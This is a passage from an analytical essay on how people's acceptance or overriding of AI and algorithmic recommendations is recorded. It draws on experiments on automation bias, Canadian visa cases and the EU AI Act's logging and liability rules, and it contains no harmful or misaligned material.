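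What the officer saw can also affect whether the process was fair. *Ocran* quotes an earlier ruling that officers need not warn applicants about doubts over the ordinary requirements for a permit, but must tell them about issues or facts outside those requirements. A suspicion about letters from one city might be one of those issues. The food technologist could have answered it with payslips or a call to her employer. If the refusal mentions only her study plan, she may rewrite the plan, apply again and meet the same suspicion.

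Her lawyer would want the working note because "check letter" shows that the officer noticed the warning. The note would not prove that the warning changed his mind, since he may have checked the letter, found it genuine and refused her because the plan really was thin.

IRCC could keep such notes without releasing them in every case. Canadian law generally shields officials' internal deliberations unless there is reason to suspect something unlawful, as Administrative Law Matters explains. Under that rule, a judge could order the release of stored notes only when an applicant had pointed to an unexplained indicator or a reason that contradicted her evidence. When officers delete the notes the same day, the judge has no notes to release, even if there is reason to suspect something unlawful.

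### The first draft of a police report

California requires more to be kept in a different setting, policing. SB 524, a 2025 state law, requires police to keep the first draft of a report that AI has written. As with an AI scribe's draft of a clinical note, comparing the draft with the signed version shows what the signer changed. If the signed report says the suspect was "reaching for his waistband" and the body-camera video does not show it, a defence lawyer with the draft could tell whether the phrase came from the software or the officer.

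Under a similar rule, IRCC would have to store both the paragraph Chinook suggested and the one the officer entered. An unchanged paragraph would not make a refusal unreasonable, since stock language can be proper under *Safarian*. But if an office left the text unchanged in 95% of its refusals, a supervisor would have good reason to read some of those files closely.

The rule would be less useful for a single applicant. A police draft describes events, so a mistake in it can become evidence against someone. Chinook's paragraph is only the wording of a refusal the officer has already chosen. For the food technologist, a rule that covered only machine-written drafts would preserve the stock sentence about her study plan but not the officer's own note, "plan thin? check letter".

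## Experiments on people whose use of advice is recorded

A visa officer who expects a lawyer to read his working notes may write fewer notes or decide differently. Case files can't show which, because the officers all worked under the same rules about what to record. Experimenters can change one rule at a time, such as who sees that a person followed advice, or how much work it takes to reject the advice.

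### Workers whose changes of mind were visible

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to label blurred photographs for $10. For each of 50 photographs, workers chose one of 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle, and then saw an AI's answer. If the two differed, they could keep their first answer or switch to the AI's. Workers knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

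A human-resources specialist then scored the workers to help decide who would be invited back at double the pay. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many final answers were right. For the others, the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew that the specialist had been told to judge only who would be most accurate in another session with the same AI, so they had no official reason to avoid using it.

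| | Switches hidden | Switches visible |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Correct first answers | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Correct final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

When the AI disagreed with their first answer, workers switched 64% of the time if nobody would know and 56% of the time if the specialist would. Over 50 photographs, a worker whose switches were visible switched about two fewer times and got one or two more answers wrong. The drops in switching and final accuracy were both significant at the 1% level, while the small difference in first answers could easily be due to chance.

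These workers might have rejected more of the AI's advice because they were judging it more carefully. Almog tested this by cancelling a random 14% of the switches made by workers whose switches were hidden. Those workers' average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by workers whose switches were visible, so the visible group's additional rejections were about as good as random ones.

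The software could count switches only because it recorded each worker's first answer. If a hospital recorded a triage nurse's view before she saw the score, its records would also show when she changed her mind, and these workers tried to avoid having such changes seen.

### The fear of looking unsure

Almog explains the behaviour with a simple model. Let p be the worker's confidence in her first answer and κ the chance that the AI is right. If she cares only about accuracy, she switches whenever p is below κ. If she expects the evaluator to mark her down for switching, she switches only when

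p ≤ κ − λ

where λ is the expected penalty for relying on the AI, measured against the reward for accuracy. With κ at 85% and λ at 10 points, she keeps any answer she is more than 75% sure of. On a photograph where she is 80% sure, she gives up five points of accuracy to look more independent.

To find out what workers thought a switch would reveal, Almog let them choose one of three compliments for their public Upwork feedback: that they worked hard, were skilled, or had confidence in their own judgement. Confidence was the choice of 11.9% of the workers whose switches were hidden, compared with 25.8% of those told that their feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more or less than average. In a later questionnaire, workers rated confidence as the least important of the three to show employers in general but the most important when working with AI.

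The fear is understandable, because a worker who switches abandons an answer she has just given, and an employer may wonder whether she would notice the AI's mistakes. But the feedback exercise probably exaggerates the fear, because its instructions reminded those workers that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers. Workers completed the exercise after labelling the photographs, so the reminder can't explain why they had switched less.

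Almog also tried to reassure half of the workers whose switches were visible by telling them that the specialist had been told that all candidates were carefully screened and had good records on the platform. The reassurance made no difference. Workers who received it switched 4.6 points less often than those whose switches were hidden, compared with 4.0 points less often for those with visible switches who didn't receive it. Many said afterwards that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

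Workers had some reason to expect a penalty, since they imposed one themselves. Ninety-three of them returned to rate other workers' profiles, with a bonus that depended partly on how accurate a highly rated colleague turned out to be. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and each extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36 points. Three more switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. This need not be prejudice, because if two workers had the same final accuracy, the one who switched less had probably got more answers right alone, and a rater might expect that ability to help in the next session too.

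*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports a smaller experiment without the job incentive. All 220 participants had to join a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus for accuracy. Half knew that the caller would also compare their AI use with the average, though no money depended on the comparison. Their switching fell by 4.5 points and their accuracy by 2.7, much as in the field experiment. Participants from ethnic minorities reacted more strongly, but the larger field experiment found no such difference.

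The same embarrassment could distort written records. Almog cites research in which people under-reported their AI use in a university survey, and another study in which physicians thought colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. A physician who follows Dan Silverboard's advice to note whether she used AI may therefore leave out some uses that an automatic log would record.

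The AI in the photograph task was more accurate than any worker was alone. A worker who copied it every time would have scored 85%, well above the average in either group, so reluctance to switch to its answers was bound to lower scores. If the AI had been right half as often, the same reluctance would have kept people from adopting its mistakes.

### The work of correcting an AI

Reviewers at the Home Office and in Allegheny County have extra work when they disagree with the software. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such work on 2,784 online participants. The participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves so they could control the errors. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and about half also had to type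 the right value whenever they marked one incorrect.

Participants who had to type accepted more wrong figures, but they also flagged fewer correct ones. In the 2025 preprint of the article, Beck and colleagues report that participants judged 68% of the figures correctly with the typing requirement and 66% without it (p = 0.028). The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics.

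These mistakes can offset each other in a participant's accuracy score, which came from seven tables, four with a wrong AI answer and three with a right one. A two-point rise in accuracy is 0.14 tables per person. If the requirement had led people to accept an extra 3% of the wrong answers, or 0.12 tables, they must have wrongly flagged about 0.26 fewer tables with right answers, a drop of almost 9 percentage points. The 3% is hypothetical, but any rise in accepted errors has to be offset in this way. At the Home Office, where a mistaken acceptance can do more harm than a mistaken rejection, this trade-off would be harmful even with no change in accuracy.

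People may have flagged fewer figures out of laziness, but false flags may also have fallen because participants had to find the right value. To do that, they had to go back to the table, where they might discover that the AI was right. The same could happen to a Home Office official who had to cite a fact from the file.

Participants noticed 82% of the wrong digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but also wrongly flagged more correct figures. A small bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference.

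Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct those marked wrong. An immigration office could similarly have a colleague enter the action that follows a decision, but the person who made the decision would have to write the reason, because only they know it.

The experiment measures the effort of supplying a number but not the discomfort of defending a decision, because participants were anonymous and had no manager who might dispute their answers. Beck and colleagues themselves ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if they had to document each rejection of an AI's recommendation.

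### A reason in the patient's chart

In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested whether having clinicians record a reason for prescribing antibiotics would reduce prescriptions for illnesses that antibiotics rarely help, such as colds and acute bronchitis. The trial covered 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and used fixed rules rather than AI.

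In some of the practices, chosen at random, a doctor who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses saw a prompt to type a justification. Whatever she typed would appear in the patient's chart as an "antibiotic justification note". If she typed nothing, the chart would read "No justification given". If she cancelled the order, the chart would contain neither.

Over 18 months, the share of these visits that ended with an antibiotic fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in practices with the justification box, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. The box accounts for about 7 percentage points of the 18-point fall (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). Clinicians in every practice had received some education about antibiotics and knew they were in a study, which may explain part of the improvement among the controls.

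The effort of typing probably isn't the main reason the box worked, because doctors could leave it empty. They may have disliked seeing "No justification given" under their names, or tried to write a reason and found that they didn't have a good one. The trial can't distinguish these explanations. In another part of the trial, doctors had nothing to type but received a monthly email saying whether they were among the practices' "top performers". Those emails reduced prescribing by about 5 percentage points, so exposure can change what doctors do even without extra work.

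The effect faded after the researchers removed the box. Linder and colleagues (2017) found that over the next 12 months, prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the practices that had used the box, while it fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control practices. Doctors had apparently been responding to the box rather than forming a new habit.

A requirement like this can also keep patients from getting treatment they need. In practices that had both the box and the emails, about 1.4% of patients who had not received an antibiotic came back with a possible bacterial infection, compared with 0.4% in the control practices. The other combinations showed no significant increase, so this may be a chance result, but anyone who introduces such a box should check for the same problem.

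The trial used the diagnosis to judge whether a prescription was inappropriate, so its main result measures how closely doctors followed a rule. The rule is well supported, and following it spares patients useless drugs. The same box attached to a sepsis model would push doctors towards the model's recommendations, right or wrong. Doctors might also learn to avoid a box that depends on the diagnosis by recording a different diagnosis, so evaluators need to check whether diagnoses change.

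### What people expect to answer for

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied whether people check machines more carefully when they have to account for their own performance. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, shows how much room for improvement there was. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was right 94% of the time. The students knew that the aid could fail but their gauges could not.

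Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Students with the aid still performed better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it.

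Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used a similar task and told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Students made fewer of these errors if they expected to justify their accuracy or their overall performance, but not if they expected to justify their speed or how well they kept the aircraft on target. If this applies to the Home Office, telling an official that a manager will review how quickly she clears her list would not make her check the recommendations more carefully.

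Results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. The feeling may not have caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also reported results by whether people felt accountable, so the same doubt applies.

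The pilots' experiment also shows that reasons given after the event can be unreliable. The pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire and shut the engine down. Most of them later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. An investigator with only their accounts would have believed that they had checked the message against the instruments.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the wider research and concluded that accountability improves people's thinking only under narrow conditions. People must know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves. The person who asks should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and want an accurate judgement. People must also not know that person's opinion, because otherwise they tend to adopt it. If they learn only afterwards that they must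 explain a decision, they mostly look for ways to defend it.

It also matters whether people expect to be judged on how they decided (process accountability) or on how things turned out (outcome accountability). Lerner and Tetlock found that process accountability was more likely to make people weigh the evidence evenly. Outcome accountability could make them cling to a failing decision in the hope of being proved right.

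A senior nurse who reviews a random sample of triage decisions without knowing the patients' outcomes comes close to these conditions. A plaintiff's lawyer does not, because he knows that the patient collapsed and the triage nurse can guess what he wants to prove. The triage nurse could write the same record quite differently depending on which reader she has in mind.

The specialist in Almog's field experiment could not judge the workers' process either, because a count of switches is the same for a worker who made 15 good ones as for a worker who made 15 bad ones. If the specialist had seen which of the AI's answers each worker rejected and whether those answers were wrong, workers would have had a reason to choose their switches well instead of making fewer.

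### When agreeing and disagreeing both have a cost

Almog's workers followed advice less when others could see them follow it. Beck's participants, and the doctors in the antibiotic trial, departed from the AI or the rule less when departing meant extra work or an entry in the chart. These results are compatible, as a small addition to Almog's model shows. If c is the cost of disagreeing, in the same units as λ, a person follows the advice when

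p ≤ κ − λ + c

The table uses invented costs and an AI that is right 85% of the time.

| Arrangement | Cost of agreeing (λ) | Cost of disagreeing (c) | Keeps her own answer if she is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the choice and there is nothing to type | 0 | 0 | 85% sure |
| An evaluator sees each switch | 10 points | 0 | 75% sure |
| She must type a reason to reject the AI's answer | 0 | 5 points | 90% sure |
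| Both | 10 points | 5 points | 80% sure |

In this model she is most accurate with a cut-off of 85%. An organisation could try to balance the two concerns, but their strength will differ between people. A new nurse may worry most about a lawsuit if she rejects a correct score, while an experienced nurse may worry more about seeming to need the software. The same requirement to give a reason could bring the experienced nurse's cut-off close to 85% and push the new nurse's well past it.

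The effect of requiring a reason therefore depends on the mistakes people were already making. Before the antibiotic trial, doctors were ignoring a sound rule in almost a quarter of visits, perhaps because patients asked for antibiotics or because prescribing had become a habit. The justification box discouraged this. Almog's workers also rejected good advice too often, even when nobody could see their switches, so making them type a reason for each rejection might have raised their accuracy. If officials already accept too many recommendations, the same requirement would worsen that problem. An organisation can find out which problem it has by checking a sample of accepted and rejected recommendations before it decides which choice should need a reason.

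### Professionals who could be sued

None of these experiments observed professionals who used an AI, knew that their choices were recorded, and faced different legal risks because of the record. The antibiotic trial comes closest in one respect, since a justification note in a real chart could be read out in court. But the advice came from a fixed rule, and the researchers did not vary the legal risk. Wilkins notes in an Arizona State University thesis that most accountability research has been about people dealing with other people rather than with automation.

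A record has a chilling effect if it deters people from making a decision or writing an honest note that they otherwise would. Almog measured such an effect on decisions by randomly varying who would see the record, and the workers' choices became less accurate. However, the workers risked losing only a $20 job and did not have to write reasons for their choices, so the experiment can't show whether people write less frankly when they expect a hostile reader. The survey by Chappidi and colleagues asked about evasion of record-keeping, but it relied on people's own reports.

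Fear of liability might push doctors in the opposite direction from the freelancers, who feared looking unsure. Mock jurors blamed a radiologist more when she had rejected a correct flag, which gives her a reason to agree. Almog cites research by Albright (2024) suggesting that algorithmic recommendations can protect the reputations of judges who make visible mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges used such recommendations differently under more public scrutiny. But Almog points out that this scrutiny came with an approaching election, so the judges' incentives had also changed.

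Separate evidence suggests that legal risk affects treatment. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied the US military health system, where active-duty patients treated at military facilities could not sue for negligence. They found suggestive evidence that this immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The study did not examine what doctors wrote down or whether they followed advice from software.

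A hospital could test the effect of a record more directly by adding a comment field to its sepsis model. It could randomly assign wards to store the comments either in the patient's chart or in a confidential quality-review file, and tell doctors which applied to them. If doctors whose comments went into the chart rejected fewer recommendations or wrote vaguer comments, that would be good evidence of a chilling effect. Reviewers would also have to judge whether the recommendations were right, because fewer rejections might mean either more caution or better decisions. The hospital could not honestly promise doctors that the quality-review file would stay out of court, because judges have not settled whether the privilege for quality reviews covers such comments.

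For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in switching as large as the one Almog found, the hospital would need about 1,750 decisions in each group, even if every decision were independent. Decisions by the same doctor or on the same ward tend to resemble each other, so the real number would be higher, and several hospitals would probably have to take part.

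## European rules on AI logs and evidence

A European hospital that tested how doctors respond to a recorded comment would be collecting data that EU law does not require. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to build automatic logging into high-risk systems and requires their customers to keep the logs. No general rule in the Act requires a record of whether a person followed the AI, or why. Such a record can still be decisive under EU law on defective products and personal data if someone disputes a decision.

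### Which systems, and from when

The Act calls the company that develops and markets a system the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. In the opening example, the supplier of the triage software is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment, visa applications and the triage of emergency patients. Under Annex I, AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, also counts as high-risk. A fixed table of drug pairs probably falls outside the Act, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce an output.

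The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved both dates.

| High-risk system | Logging, retention and oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products | From 2 August 2028 |
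| On the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
| The same, but intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

A private clinic that installs triage software in mid-2027 may therefore never have to keep the logs the Act requires, unless the supplier significantly redesigns the product after 2 December.

### Looking for the override in the text

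The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically. The events must be relevant to identifying risks, following the product after its sale and monitoring its operation. A lawyer could argue that these events include overrides, because overrides may be the first sign of a fault. For example, triage nurses might downgrade 40 patients in a week because the software misreads one brand of heart monitor.

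The wording of Article 12 makes that argument difficult. The article is about tracing how the system functions, and triage software can't log an override that a nurse enters in a separate hospital record. It mentions the people who check an output only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database, where the log must identify whoever verified the result. Lawmakers evidently could have required names in other cases, but they required neither names nor reasons.

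Even the log for biometric identification may not show how people checked a match. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The log must identify these people but need not record what any of them looked at.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems in general to be designed to help staff stay aware of automation bias and to let them disregard, override or reverse an output. No one has to record whether staff ever do so, and a system whose outputs they have never overridden could still comply.

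Article 19, reproduced in DATUREX's *Automatically generated logs*, requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the matching duty for deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These logs do not include a reason that a nurse types into the hospital's own record.

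Article 26 comes closer to requiring a record of the human's part in a decision when police use software to identify a suspect from recorded footage. Police must document each use in the police file, and they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the software's output. A careful officer would write down what else she relied on, but the article expressly requires only a record of the use.

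Control over the logs can also be a problem. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe their work with a bank on recruitment software that relies on another company's language model. They warn that the software's provider may not get the technical information it needs to prove compliance, which also makes it harder for the employer to oversee the system. A rejected candidate might then be unable to reach anyone who knows which version of the model ranked her.

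A provider can fill the gap on overrides through its instructions for use. Article 14 lets it specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow the instructions. If the instructions require nurses to enter a reason whenever they depart from the score, the hospital would probably have to make sure they do, though it keeps some freedom in how to organise the work. The provider would learn from these reasons where its software fails. But it would have little incentive to ask for reasons when nurses agree with the score, because a record with reasons only for overrides suits a provider that wants to blame the nurse.

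Guidance may go further than the Act. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must also issue guidelines on deployers' duties, and *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, already advises logging users' changes and actions. Automated compliance checks, however, could overlook missing records of overrides. *ComplianceAtlas* sorts compliance failures into 20 types, including having no working way to override an output and keeping logs for less than six months. None of the types covers a missing record of an override or the reason for it, so a hospital could pass every check without recording why its staff overrode the AI.

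### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of a decision. According to RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the decision must be based on the output of an Annex III system and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure and is subject to exceptions in EU or national law.

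A deployer can hardly explain the AI's role honestly if it doesn't know whether its employee followed the output. Article 86 is therefore the best argument in the Act for recording overrides and agreement, though it doesn't require either to be recorded. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation should cover the specific data used and how those data led to the outcome, so that people can recognise a violation of their rights. Where an employee made the final decision, the explanation would have to include what the employee contributed.

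However, Article 86 may not cover some people whom an employee refused against the AI's advice, because it applies only to decisions taken "on the basis of the output". If a loan applicant gets a passing score from the AI but an underwriter turns her down, the bank could argue that it refused her despite the output. Someone refused in line with the score would then have a clearer right to an explanation than she does.

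The right's start date is also unclear. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, and the Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that it owes no explanation before then.

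### Software as a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets injured people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

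A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The process is generally narrower than the US discovery that malpractice plaintiffs use to obtain audit trails. Under the directive's recitals, a defendant may have to compile evidence it already holds into a new document, so a supplier could not refuse to extract one patient's scores just because no such list existed.

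If the defendant fails to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut the presumption. The claimant must still show that the defect caused the injury, but separate presumptions can help with that.

Under the directive, a claimant can seek compensation from the manufacturer of the software or of a faulty component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also seek it from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and in some cases from other firms in the supply chain. A company that substantially modifies a product can also be liable.

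A patient cannot sue a nurse, or a hospital that only uses the software, under the directive. The patient has to sue them under national law, usually for negligence or breach of contract. A hospital that built its own triage model may be open to a claim under the directive, because the definition of a manufacturer includes those who develop a product for their own use.

Lenders and public agencies that only use software are outside the directive too. The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A refused loan is an economic loss, so a borrower can't use the directive even if a software fault lowered her credit score.

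In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered some of these users. It would have let courts order organisations that use high-risk AI to disclose evidence, and presume a breach of duty if they refused. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a patient who suspects that the nurse was at fault, rather than the software, must rely on national disclosure rules.

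### Six months of logs and a claim after two years

Suppose a supplier first releases the triage software in January 2028, a hospital in Leipzig installs it, and the man from the opening example collapses in the hospital's waiting room and survives with brain damage.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | Triage and collapse |
| 1 September 2028 | The six-month minimum ends, and the hospital and supplier delete their logs |
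| 1 March 2030 | He sues |
| 1 March 2031 | Earliest end of the directive's three-year limit, which runs from when he knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the liable company |

Without the log, he does not know whom to sue. His file still contains his age, his complaint, a heart rate of 118 and the category "standard", but not what the software recommended. If the software scored him 82 and recommended "very urgent", and the nurse overrode it, his claim is against the hospital under national law. If a fault produced a score of 41 and a recommendation of "standard", and the nurse agreed, he has a claim against the supplier under the directive, and perhaps one against the hospital too.

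| Party | Could prove with the log | Can still prove without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Whether the nurse overrode the software or followed it | His recorded symptoms, his category and his injury |
| Supplier | That the software gave the right advice, if the score was 82 | How that release generally performed |
| Nurse and hospital | That the software misled her, if the score was 41 | The measurements in the file and what she remembers |

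The supplier's missing log is unlikely to count as a failure to disclose, because the duty covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a supplier that deleted its log as soon as the law allowed no longer has it. Courts will have to decide whether to treat deletion differently when the supplier had obvious warning of the patient's claim.

The result would differ if the software had never been able to log anything. The directive's recitals treat the absence of legally required logging as a breach of product safety rules, and a product that breaches rules meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered is presumed defective. A supplier that never built logging could therefore be worse off than one that deleted its logs after six months.

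The court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but proving it is excessively difficult, for example because the software is so complex. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, so the patient's expert could study how that release handled similar patients. If the supplier also kept a working copy of that release, the expert could rerun the case, though the nurse might have entered a different heart rate from the one in the patient's file.

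The hospital may have deleted its log too soon. Six months is only a minimum, and German law requires hospitals to keep patient records for ten years after treatment ends. French hospitals must generally keep them for twenty years. These periods apply to the score if it belongs in the patient record. In Germany, that depends on whether the score was medically important to the man's treatment, which is easier to argue if the nurse read it than if she never opened it.

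German law also presumes that a medically necessary measure did not happen if nobody recorded it. Suppose the nurse took a second heart rate of 84 and entered it only as her reason in the triage software. If the hospital later deletes that entry, a court may presume that she never took the reading.

Under Article 26, banks and other regulated financial firms must keep AI logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires, so that law determines how long they keep them. Medical device makers must keep the technical documentation for each type of device for at least ten years after they sell the last one, but it describes the product and would not contain the man's score.

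If the man suspects early that software was involved, he can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to request a copy of the personal data the hospital holds about him, including his score, without suing anyone. He can also require the hospital to keep data it would otherwise delete if he needs it for a legal claim. He has to act before 1 September and know that a score existed. Article 26 of the AI Act helps with the second condition by requiring deployers of Annex III systems to tell people that they are subject to one.

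### Scores that count as decisions

The GDPR also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make them only if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 on a case involving a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the rest as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

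The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation, since the lender would be unable to explain the score and the agency would not have to. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low, which means their low-side override rate was close to zero.

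Under the ruling, SCHUFA's legal position depends on what its customers do. SCHUFA does not see a bank's files, so it needs the bank's override records to know whether its own score counts as a decision. The bank may not want to share them, especially if they show that its underwriters rarely depart from the score.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the credit agency must explain to the customer, in an intelligible way, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the customer's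 interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

This goes further than a US adverse action notice, which need not explain how each factor counted. The ruling also affects the value of the AI Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86. Before the Act was adopted, an AlgoSoc opinion article questioned what Article 86 would add if the GDPR already contained such a right, but concluded that it could still be useful. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Article 86 is probably most useful for decisions in which a person has the final word, since the GDPR right the Court explained concerns automated decisions.

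### Two banks with the same override rate

To stay outside the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions, an organisation has to show that a person really decided. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, human review that is only a "token gesture" does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Under the same guidelines, organisations should record how far people are involved as part of their impact assessment, but this record covers the process as a whole rather than each case.

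Courts may hold a lack of evidence against the organisation. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

An override rate does not supply the missing proof, because it can be the same at a bank that reviews files and one that does not. For example, two banks might each receive 3,000 applications that score below the cut-off and approve 450 of them. At both banks, 600 of the 3,000 applicants have payslips on file that show income the score missed.

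| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, payslips show extra income | 390 of 600 (65%) | 90 of 600 (15%) |
| Approved, no extra income | 60 of 2,400 (2.5%) | 360 of 2,400 (15%) |
| Low-side override rate | 15% | 15% |

Bank A's approvals mostly follow the payslips, which suggests somebody read them. Bank B approves the same share of applicants whatever their payslips show. This could happen if a manager had told underwriters to override about one score in seven to look independent. Other facts in the files could also explain Bank B's choices, so an investigator would want to check its recorded reasons before concluding that.

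Bank A's pattern does not prove human review either, because a program that reads payslips could produce it. The audit trail would help, since 60 loan approvals from one login in a minute would show that no underwriter was reading the files.

A very low override rate is also ambiguous, as it was for nH Predict. Underwriters may be deferring to the score, or they may have found little that it missed.

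These comparisons describe a bank's general practice, but an applicant disputes one decision. If nobody at Bank A opened her file, the refusal was automated, even if underwriters read the other 2,999 files carefully. To show that it was not automated, the bank would need a log of the documents the underwriter opened and a written reason that refers to one of them, such as "March payslip shows the same income as the application". A bank that asked for reasons only when underwriters overrode the score would not have this reason, because the underwriter agreed with the score.
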